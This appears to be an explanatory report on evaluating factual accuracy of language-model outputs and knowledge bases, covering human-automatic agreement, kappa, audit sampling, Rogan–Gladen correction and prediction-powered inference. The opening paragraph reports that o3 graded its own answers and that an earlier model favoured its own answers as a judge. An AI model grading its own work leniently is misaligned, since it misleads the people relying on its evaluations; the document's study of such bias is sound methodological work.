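On questions from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. However, o3 was also the grader, so it judged some of its own answers, and an earlier model had favoured its own answers in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. If o3 graded its own answers too leniently, the true difference would be larger than reported. Browsing should reduce this problem because the grader has to look for outside evidence, but it does not remove it.

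As with neutral triples, the error rate depends on how the checker counts "unsure" claims. When a grader marks 85 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 5% if the unsure claims count as correct, 5.6% if the checker leaves them out, and 15% if they count as errors.

GPTKB's headline figures count only the triples that the judge labels true, so every undecided triple lowers the score. An error rate that counts only false triples has the opposite bias, because undecided triples don't raise it. For the first GPTKB, the same 1,000 verdicts give a precision of 31% and an error rate of 7%.

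## How closely automatic verdicts match human ones

Researchers test an automatic check by having people label some of the facts and counting how often the two verdicts match. The share of matching verdicts is called raw agreement. A poor check can still have high raw agreement, and mistakes in the human labels can lower the score of a good one.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose people label 1,000 facts and find 950 of them true. An automatic check also accepts 950 of the 1,000, so both report a precision of 95%. Their verdicts on individual facts could still differ, as in this invented example:

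| | People: true | People: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Check rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The automatic and human verdicts matched on 920 of the 1,000 facts (92%). But the automatic check caught only 10 of the 50 false facts, and 40 of the 50 facts it rejected were true. A program that accepted every fact without searching would reach 95% agreement, because 95% of the facts are true.

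Kappa is a score that allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If human judges and an automatic check each label 95% of the facts true, independently of each other, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the facts by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. If each labelled half of the facts true, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

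Kappa treats the automatic and human verdicts alike, so it doesn't show which is right when they differ. It is also unstable when false facts are rare, and a sample of 100 facts from this collection would contain only about five false ones. It is more informative to report separately how often people confirm the accepted facts and the rejected facts, as Cohen and colleagues did for their string test.

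Researchers can also keep true facts from dominating the sample by choosing equal numbers of facts that the judge accepted and rejected. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with about 100 claims for each of two annotators. The resulting agreement rate applies only to a balanced sample. If people agree with 98% of a judge's acceptances and 70% of its rejections, overall agreement is 84% on a balanced sample but 95% when the judge accepts nine facts in ten.

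Some disagreements in that test were about the labelling rules, so better searching would not have settled them. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that an annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

### Three checks on the same biographies

Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic checks with human labels on 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. After 40 minutes of training and 50 practice claims, three university students with full access to the web labelled each claim supported or unsupported. The majority label served as the standard. The students' agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.77.

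| Check | Evidence | Agreement with the majority | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page does not support the claim | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE cost about a seventh as much as SAFE. SAFE's time is for running the steps one after another, so running them in parallel would be faster.

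Zhao and colleagues do not report the share of claims that people found supported, but their other figures imply it. The students were unanimous on 685 claims and split two to one on the remaining 101, so any two of them agreed on 91.4% of claims on average. With a kappa of 0.77, this implies chance agreement of about 63%, which means that one verdict, presumably "supported", made up about 76% of the labels.

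A program that accepted every claim would therefore have matched the majority on between 72% and 80% of them. FActScore's 70.0% is no better. FActScore can still be useful, because a claim that the Wikipedia page supports is probably true.

If SAFE and BAFE also accepted about 76% of the claims, their kappas against the majority would be about 0.58 and 0.71. BAFE would then come close to the students' agreement with one another. But a majority of three is easier to match than a single person, because it cancels out some individual mistakes.

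BAFE's lead over SAFE is 38 claims. Claims in the same biography often depend on the same sources, so a few of the 18 biographies could account for much of the difference. The comparison may also favour BAFE because it reads Wikipedia and Google results, which the instructions suggested to the students as sources. If a Wikipedia page was wrong, the students and BAFE could make the same mistake, and it would count as agreement.

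The level of agreement may also differ for other sets of claims. Over 90% of the claims passed in the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues later checked with BAFE, so the balance of false rejections and false acceptances there could be quite different from that in the 786 labelled claims.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the claims on which the students had disagreed and attributed 24% of the disagreements to annotation errors. Most of the rest came from ambiguous claims or different levels of strictness. One claim was that Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. Some students accepted it because articles describe how he defended the country against external threats. Others did not think that defence amounted to stability, so an automatic check could not agree with both groups.

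### Similar averages in GPTKB 2.0

For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues had a person label 200 triples and a language-model judge label 1,000 others. The person rated 94.5% true and the judge 92.8%. These rates are close, but they do not measure how often the person and the judge would agree on the same triple.

Suppose the person and the judge had labelled the same triples, with the person rejecting 5.5% and the judge 7.2%. They would disagree on 1.7% of the triples if the judge rejected everything the person did plus a few more, and on 12.7% if they rejected completely different triples. Raw agreement could therefore be anywhere from 87.3% to 98.3%, and kappa from slightly below zero to 0.86.

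The averages are also uncertain. The person labelled 200 triples and the judge 1,000, so the person's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points below the judge's to about 5 points above it. The person labelled 2.0% of the triples false (four triples) and the judge 0.5% (five triples), a difference that could be due to chance. One of the triples the person marked false gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, an economics book about how wages are set. A more lenient reader might have called it plausible.

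Two of the researchers served as the human annotators. The first rated 94.5% of the 200 triples true, and the second labelled 100 of them and rated 90% true. They agreed on 90 of those 100, but at those rates they would match on about 85% by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was probably only about 0.3. The choice of annotator also moved the estimate by up to 4.5 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the human and the automatic judge.

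The instructions mattered even more. While choosing a model for the project, Hu and colleagues assessed 200 triples from GPT-5.1 by hand without a description of the subject, and found 83.5% true. That is 11 points below the later human figure, when annotators had descriptions. The automatic judges also gave lower ratings without descriptions. The comparison is rough because the triples were different, but it suggests that missing context affects people and models similarly. Anyone using human verdicts as a standard therefore has to specify what the annotators could see.

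### When the grader finds more errors than people

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that its factuality grader agreed with people 75% of the time. The grader, a language model with web access, looked for errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed the claims it had extracted. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did.

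The 75% agreement rate is low if most of the claims were true. If people had accepted 90% of them, a program that accepted everything would have matched people 90% of the time. OpenAI's case for the grader therefore depends on its inspection of the disagreements.

People probably missed errors. To spot a wrong date in a fluent paragraph, a person has to suspect it and then look it up, and someone short of time may let it pass. A program can search for every claim and show its evidence, so a person who would not have found the mistake can still confirm it.

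Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether human annotators could pick the better of two answers when one contained planted errors. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, then added one to three errors to one answer in each pair, such as a wrong name, number or date. Some differences were small, as in a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa where one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

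Three annotators without specialist knowledge chose a tie 18% of the time on average. When they chose an answer, they were right 76.8% of the time. Counting ties as failures would lower their score to about 63%. The best automatic judges with a web-search tool scored about 80% to 81%.

The lead over people is small for a test with 100 pairs, and searching was not the only reason for it. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 78% when prompted to write its own answer first and 63% when asked only to choose the better text. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may have lowered people's scores. The reference labels are also imperfect, because the researchers corrected only the obvious errors in the other answer. The task also differed from OpenAI's, because choosing the better of two answers does not require a verdict on each claim.

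These results make OpenAI's reading plausible, but its summary leaves out the counts that would test it. A grader can find more errors than people and still be wrong more often. Suppose it disagrees with people on 250 of 1,000 claims, as in this invented breakdown:

| Disagreement | Claims | Actually errors | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader reports an error, people do not | 200 | 110 | 90 |
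| People report an error, grader does not | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The grader found 110 errors that people missed, and people found only 40 that it missed. But the grader also flagged 90 correct claims as errors. Overall, people were right on 130 of the disputed claims and the grader on 120. OpenAI's statement would be true of this grader even though it was slightly less accurate than the people.

OpenAI does not say how many claims people checked, how long they had, how often they agreed with one another, or who inspected the disagreements. A neutral referee would come from outside the project and see both sides' evidence without knowing which side was the model. People assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the test could not reveal errors in claims the grader had skipped.

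With only 75% agreement, the grader's verdict on a single claim needs checking, but the grader may still be good enough to detect a large difference between models. OpenAI used it to report that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of false claims than o3. Random grading errors are unlikely to create a gap that large, though a grader that was more lenient towards one model's style could exaggerate it.

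Smaller differences are less reliable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training a model to be more factual. Changing either the judge or the source of evidence affected the results more than any of the methods did.

The system card gives no separate agreement figure for the o3 grader that OpenAI used on public benchmarks. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied an August update, describes a similar grader with web access but gives no agreement figure either. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by about 60% on three sets of difficult prompts, including one of conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and another of medical, legal and financial questions. The 75% figure from 2025 is a poor guide to these results, because the prompts have changed and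 the grader may have too.

A second language model would be a cheap way to check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that three model judges agreed with one another on 89.4% of verdicts about whether an answer was correct and 92.3% of verdicts about whether a model had properly declined to answer, but agreement with people was only 84%. Those judges compared answers with a reference instead of searching the web, but models that read the same search results could also share errors.

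### Experts make mistakes too

Specialists can also miss errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports that AI agents had compiled. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The claims included hidden test items with known answers, most of which were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to contain an error.

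Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden items right. The final test set had 143 such items, 120 of them altered, so someone who marked everything unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 altered items, even if they wrongly rejected all 23 genuine ones. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the errors.

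The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI agents, one after another. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues also report how people's answers changed after they saw an agent's verdict:

| Before the review | Share of hidden items | Result after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, agent right | 28.0% | Person corrected four in five |
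| Person right, agent wrong | 16.1% | Agent misled the person in about one in six |
| Both right | 44.8% | All stayed right |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | None corrected |

People were therefore better at judging evidence than at finding it. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, but that would not explain why people so often accepted the agent's correct answers and rejected its wrong ones.

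Huang and colleagues tested their own checker on Factcheck-Bench, an existing set of human-labelled claims, and it matched 82.0% of the labels. After reviewing the mismatches, they raised its estimated accuracy to 93.0%. Many of the original labels were probably wrong or ambiguous, but a review limited to mismatches can only raise the score, because nobody rechecks the claims that the checker and the original label both got wrong. OpenAI's inspection of disagreements has the same limitation.

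Research reports are much harder to check than most triples. A specialist would probably score above 60.8% on questions such as which league the Boston Celtics play in. But a crawler also produces triples about obscure chemicals and minor officials, and a person who knows nothing about the subject could easily miss a mistake in those.

### Who should set the standard

Human labels vary greatly in the time and care behind them. The next two studies show the range.

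In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with fact-checking experience labelled about 8,800 small items from the records of AI research agents. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item and reached a kappa of 0.83. They then discussed every disagreement until all their labels matched, so the perfect final agreement is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a slower method to check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to Japanese questions. Three professional annotators judged whether each claim was true on a stated date. All three saw the same preselected web pages, from sources such as government bodies, newspapers and listed companies, and recorded the passage they based each verdict on. The date was necessary because the answers to 46% of the questions could change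 over time.

| Study | Annotators | Time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Two people with fact-checking experience | 10–20 seconds per item | Kappa 0.83 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three trained students | About 46 seconds per claim, if each worked ten hours | Kappa 0.77 |
| Hu and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Not stated | Agreement on 90 of 100 triples |
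| Niwa and colleagues | Three professionals | About $7.50 per claim | 94% agreement on 50 relabelled claims |
| Huang and colleagues | PhD-level specialists | About 25 minutes per claim over all rounds | 60.8% correct alone, 90.9% after reviews |

The 94% agreement in the Japanese study comes from two further annotators who were given the passage behind the original judgement. It therefore shows that people can agree on what a passage means, but not that they would find the same passage. Even with about nine candidate pages per claim, 29.2% of the claims had the final label "not enough information".

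Niwa and colleagues also had a useful rule for combining labels. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found nothing, they used the label from the one with evidence. Under a majority vote, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, two students who missed an obscure page could outvote the one who found it. But Niwa and colleagues' rule gives more weight to a single annotator who misreads a page, so someone else should check the passage that annotator recorded.

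For ordinary triples, such as birthplaces and sports leagues, the best standard is probably the judgement of two or more trained people who did not build the system. Crowd workers can do this if they have several minutes per fact and can search freely, but not from memory or in a few seconds. Researchers know their own guidelines best, but they have an interest in the result, so someone outside the project should check at least some of their labels. Technical triples need specialists, who should also record their evidence.

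Annotators should label each fact before seeing the automatic verdict, because otherwise their agreement with it means little. When the human and automatic verdicts differ, another person can compare the evidence for each without knowing which verdict came from the model. That person should also recheck some facts on which the verdicts agreed, in case both were wrong.

Careful labelling costs $7.50 per fact, so labelling 1,000 facts would cost $7,500, more than the $6,992 in model fees that Hu and colleagues paid to build all of GPTKB 2.0. Most projects can therefore afford careful labels for only a few hundred facts.

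## Correcting the estimate with a hand-labelled sample

People label a random sample of the check's verdicts, called an audit sample, to estimate how often the check is wrong. A few hundred labels can be enough to correct the precision estimate for a whole collection.

### The published audit

When Cohen and colleagues audited their string check, 4.1% of the accepted facts were wrong and 22% of the rejected facts were true.

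The sample size is ambiguous. The researchers drew 500 facts for each verdict from the simple and full crawlers, which could mean 500 from the two together or 500 from each, making 1,000 per verdict. The first reading is simpler, but 4.1% of 500 is 20.5, which is not a whole number of facts, whereas 4.1% of 1,000 is 41. The table gives 95% intervals for both readings. The method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100.

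| | Rate | Interval with 500 facts | Interval with 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted facts that were wrong | 4.1% | 2.7% to 6.2% | 3.0% to 5.5% |
| Rejected facts that were true | 22% | 18.6% to 25.8% | 19.5% to 24.7% |

Either sample is large enough to show that the check's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections.

### From the two rates to a corrected precision

In this section, p is the share of facts that the check accepts, a is the share of accepted facts that are wrong, and b is the share of rejected facts that are true. True facts are either accepted or rejected, so adding the two groups gives the true precision:

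true precision = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Cohen and colleagues did not apply this correction, but their published rates are enough to try it on the main set's two-hop graphs. For every 1,000 facts from the simple crawler, the check accepted 434 and rejected 566. If 4.1% of the accepted facts were wrong, 416 were true. If 22% of the rejected facts were true, that adds 125. The corrected precision is 54.1%, compared with the reported 43.4%.

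For the full crawler, the same calculation raises the figure from 82.0% to 82.6%, so the gap between the crawlers shrinks from 38.6 points to 28.5. With 500 audited facts per verdict, sampling error in a and b adds a margin of about 2.2 points either way for the simple crawler and 1.6 for the full one. The full crawler's margin is larger than its 0.6-point correction, so its reported figure could be slightly too low or too high.

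The check is conservative, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, only when (1 − p)b is larger than pa, that is, when p is below b/(a + b). With the published rates, this threshold is 84.3%. If the check accepted 95% of a model's facts, the same rates would put the true precision at 92.2%, so the check would overstate it by 2.8 percentage points.

The published figures of 43.4% and 82.0% also include some human labels, which need no correction. If people labelled 30% of each graph and the published error rates applied to the rest, the corrected figures would be 51.5% and 82.5%.

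### Why the pooled rates may mislead

Cohen and colleagues published one pair of error rates, a and b, for two crawlers of very different quality, but these rates depend on how many of the facts are true.

If a model never makes a mistake, every fact that the check rejects is true, so b is 100% and a is zero. If the check accepts 88% of this model's facts, correcting that figure with the published rates gives an estimated precision of 87%, but the true precision is 100%.

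Two other measures, sensitivity and specificity, avoid this problem. Sensitivity is the share of true facts that the check accepts, and specificity is the share of false facts that it rejects. Each is calculated from only one kind of fact, so neither has to change when the mix of true and false facts changes.

Calculating them from the audit requires the share of facts that the check accepted across both crawlers. Cohen and colleagues do not give it for the audited pool, but the midpoint of 43.4% and 82.0% is about 63%. At that rate, 1,000 facts would divide like this:

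| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 604 | 26 | 630 |
| Check rejects | 81 | 289 | 370 |
| Total | 685 | 315 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 604/685, or about 0.88, and specificity is 289/315, or about 0.92. If both crawlers share these values, their true precisions are about 44% and 92%.

| | Simple crawler | Full crawler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 43.4% | 82.0% | 38.6 points |
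| Corrected, with the same a and b for both | 54.1% | 82.6% | 28.5 points |
| Corrected, with the same sensitivity and specificity for both | about 44% | about 92% | about 48 points |

The two corrections imply that the check was biased against different crawlers. Nearly all of the adjustment goes to the simple crawler when a and b are fixed, but to the full crawler when sensitivity and specificity are fixed.

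The third row also depends on the 63% figure. The simple crawler produced more triples, so if the pool reflected each crawler's output, the check would have accepted about 55% of it. The corrected figures would then be 48% and 97%. If each crawler supplied half of the audited facts for each verdict, the corrected figures would be 44% and 88%. In every case, the gap is wider than the reported one.

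The published audit cannot show which assumption is right, but a small audit of the full crawler probably could. If a and b are the same for both crawlers, about 22% of the facts that the check rejected from the full crawler are true. If sensitivity and specificity are the same instead, the 63% acceptance rate implies that about 61% of them are true. In a sample of 50 rejected facts, people would find about 11 true facts in the first case and about 30 in the second.

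Cohen and colleagues may already have had better evidence than their published figures, which combine human labels with automatic verdicts. People labelled a random 20% of the two-hop triples, roughly 1,200 from the simple crawler and 520 from the full one. If the triples were independent, those labels alone would give each crawler's precision to within about three percentage points, without correction.

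### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The calculation with fixed sensitivity and specificity comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a fact check, it becomes

true precision = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the full crawler, the corrected estimate is (0.820 + 0.918 − 1) / (0.881 + 0.918 − 1), or 92%.

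Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges. They argue that a judge with the same prompt should be as likely to accept a true answer in one collection as in another, and likewise for a false answer, even when one collection contains a larger share of true answers. In a simulation, they held the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, set the true accuracy of the test answers to 50%, and varied the accuracy of the hand-labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the estimate from the correction with fixed a and b moved away from 50%.

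Statisticians who use machine-learning classifiers to produce official figures have the same problem. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) analyses the bias of the a-and-b correction when the true share changes after labelling. The bias grows with the size of the change, but more slowly for an accurate classifier.

Fixed sensitivity and specificity are still an assumption, which Lee and colleagues built into their simulation. The assumption may well fail for the two crawlers, because the facts the full crawler keeps may also be the easiest to find by search. The check's sensitivity would then be higher for the full crawler, and 92% would be too high.

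*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correction made the estimate worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval well away from zero.

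The formula amplifies such mistakes because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts true and false facts equally often. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The string check's J is about 0.80 based on the pooled rates, so the formula amplifies its errors far less, but nobody has measured its J for each crawler separately.

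### Designing a sound audit

An auditor who samples each system separately needs neither assumption. Each model then has its own a and b, measured on its own facts, and its precision is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. The same applies to a new version of the model, a new search service or a longer window of text.

For each system, the auditor should label random samples of accepted and rejected facts, then weight each group's results by its share of the whole collection. Labelling only the rejected facts may be a good way to recover true ones, but it doesn't show how many accepted facts are false. Pooling the labels without weights also gives the wrong answer. If people label equal numbers of accepted and rejected facts and find that 4.1% of the accepted facts are false and 22% of the rejected facts are true, then 59% of the sample is true, whatever share of the crawler's facts was accepted.

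Annotators should receive the two kinds of fact in random order and without the program's verdicts. Someone who knows the program has rejected a fact may search less hard for evidence supporting it, which would lower b. Annotators should also be free to use other queries and sources, because someone who sees only the program's 40 words cannot detect a failed search. Researchers should decide how to resolve disagreements between annotators before labelling starts.

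It also helps to record the relation type, because a containment match may work well for birthplaces and badly for dates or lists of works, and a single average hides the difference. *KGEval* (2016), a study of estimating the accuracy of automatically built knowledge bases, similarly argues for measuring each relation, since the results show where the construction process needs work. But a relation with only 40 labels has a margin of error of up to 15 points either way. With a few hundred labels in total, broad groups such as places, people, dates and numbers make more sense.

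Drawing triples one by one can waste time because an annotator has to learn about a new subject for each. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a faster design that draws subjects first, giving those with more triples a higher chance of selection, and then labels a limited number of triples about each. The annotator can use the same pages for several facts. However, errors about one subject tend to occur together, especially in a two-hop graph, so ten facts about one person contain less information than ten facts about different people. The interval has to account for this. One way is to repeatedly resample whole subjects and recalculate the precision.

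An audit can also handle a judge that uses more than two labels. The auditor multiplies the share of facts with each label by the share of those facts that people find true, then adds the results. This would have been especially useful for the first GPTKB, where 61% of the verdicts were "plausible". An audit of 400 verdicts, divided in proportion to the labels, would include 244 plausible triples. That is enough to estimate the share of plausible triples that are true to within about six points, which would reduce the uncertainty they add to overall precision to about four points either way.

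### Spending 400 labels

Suppose an auditor can label 400 facts and wants to compare the two crawlers. A simple plan is to label 200 facts for each crawler, split between accepted and rejected facts in the same proportions as the check's verdicts. That means 87 accepted and 113 rejected facts for the simple crawler, and 164 accepted and 36 rejected for the full one. The findings in this table are invented.

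| | Simple crawler | Full crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by the check | 43.4% | 82.0% |
| Accepted facts labelled | 87, of which 7 wrong | 164, of which 3 wrong |
| Rejected facts labelled | 113, of which 14 true | 36, of which 16 true |
| Corrected precision | 46.9% | 88.5% |
| 95% interval | 42.7% to 51.2% | 85.1% to 91.9% |

For the simple crawler, the corrected precision is 0.434 × 80/87 + 0.566 × 14/113, or 46.9%. If n₁ is the number of accepted facts in the sample and n₂ the number of rejected ones, the margin on either side is

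1.96 × √[p²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/n₂].

This gives 4.2 points for the simple crawler and 3.4 for the full one. Labelling 200 facts at random without using the verdicts would give about 6.9 and 4.4 points. The verdicts help because they split the facts into a mostly true group and a group with more false facts, leaving less variation within each group.

The gap between the crawlers in this example is 41.6 points, with an interval from 36.2 to 47.0. This interval would exclude both gaps calculated from the pooled rates, 28.5 and about 48 points.

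The margin formula assumes that the facts are independent, and it fails when a group contains no errors. If none of the 164 accepted facts were wrong, the formula would treat a as exactly zero, although a true rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in five. Lee and colleagues handle a similar problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels before calculating the interval.

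A good default is to group answers by automatic score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and weight the human labels, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They tested sampling plans on four collections already fully labelled by people, including answers with cited evidence from 19 systems. With ten groups, the best further correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main comparisons.

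Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also found proportional sampling effective. They grouped GPT-5.5's benchmark answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 points with proportional sampling and by 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels, because equal sampling wasted labels on tiny groups.

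Unequal sampling can still help with only two groups. In the invented example, dividing the full crawler's labels equally between accepted and rejected facts would reduce its margin from 3.4 points to 2.8, because almost all the accepted facts are true while the rejected ones are mixed. But the auditor cannot know this in advance. Liu and colleagues found that moving labels away from answers with confident scores increases the error if people's verdicts on those answers turn out to vary.

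A small pilot can guide the choice of labelling plan. For 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version of this approach gave more accurate estimates than a plan based on scores alone, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. With just 400 labels, it is safer to fix the plan before labelling starts.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general method that also combines many automatic verdicts with a small number of human labels. The method starts with the automatic average for the whole collection, then subtracts the average error in the labelled sample. The paper traces the idea to the difference estimator, an older tool from survey research.

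Suppose people label 200 facts drawn at random from the simple crawler's output. The check accepts 90 of them, but people find 100 true, because the check wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 18. The check's figure for the sample is therefore 45% instead of 50%, which is five points too low. Adding five points to the 43.4% for the whole collection gives a corrected estimate of 48.4%.

The other methods give slightly different estimates from the same 200 labels. The margins below are calculated as if the 43.4% were exact, which is reasonable for a collection of about 6,000 facts.

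| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 47.8% | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 48.4% | ±4.9 points |
| p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b | 48.8% | ±4.7 points |

This order matches the theory. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. It also shows that the best estimator replaces each verdict with the share of facts given that verdict that are true. With two verdicts, that amounts to the a-and-b formula.

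The a-and-b formula is the best choice when people have labelled a random sample of the collection being checked. Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly when the labels come from another collection with a different share of true facts, and then only if the check's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both collections. Prediction-powered inference does not solve the problem of using labels from another collection, because it requires the check's average error to be the same in both.

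The main advantage of prediction-powered inference is that it also works with scores. If a judge gives each fact a probability of being true instead of a yes or no, the method can use those probabilities without a cut-off. If the scores are poor, though, the estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the automatic scores. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the original method.

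Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, let that weight differ between groups of answers. This suits a search-based check, because a judge may easily confirm a correct answer that appears in Wikipedia but find nothing that supports or contradicts a wrong one. A checker could therefore trust the scores more for relations that the web covers well.

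### How many labels a judge can save

A language-model judge can check millions of facts, but it does not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a model's accuracy: labelling a random sample of answers, or using the labels to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity and then applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. They tested 56 combinations of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Using the judge reduced the number of labels in only six of them, and never did so on a benchmark that also includes images.

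Even when a model judge agreed with human labels often, using it did not always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of the answers were right, so even a judge that accepted nearly all of them would have agreed with the human labels often.

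Their formula gives mixed results for the string check too. With the pooled sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen would need a little over half as many labels as random checking for the simple crawler, but more than twice as many for the full one. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that the auditor can choose how many true and false facts to label without having to find them first.

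These results count against Rogan–Gladen more than against using automatic verdicts at all. Sampling accepted and rejected facts separately still reduced both margins in the 400-label example. However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. A judge with good search results may be more accurate than a model answering from memory, but an auditor would have to show that.

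In practice, some judges don't reduce the number of human labels needed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI responses. Adding the judges' scores to a small set of ratings typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged and widened the intervals at every budget tested. Very small samples are also a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, but that is only enough for the method to run acceptably. With 15 labels, a precision near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points if the judge added no information.

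### What to report

Fiedler recommends that evaluations state whether their figures are corrected, which correction method they use, and whether the models share one set of error rates. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals and, for comparisons, the difference in Youden's J between the models. If J is low or differs greatly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

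For a search-based check, readers also need the date, the search service, the query, the amount of text kept and the decision rule. The report should give the uncorrected share of accepted facts next to the corrected precision, and the raw counts from the audit, so that others can repeat the calculation. It should keep human and automatic labels separate. A short statement can hold most of this, as in this version based on the invented audit of the full crawler:

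The check accepted 82.0% of 2,610 two-hop facts. Two annotators, who could not see the verdicts, labelled a random sample of 164 accepted and 36 rejected facts from this crawler. They found 3 of the accepted facts wrong and 16 of the rejected facts true. The corrected precision is 88.5% (95% interval 85.1% to 91.9%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not annotator mistakes, and it assumes the facts are independent.
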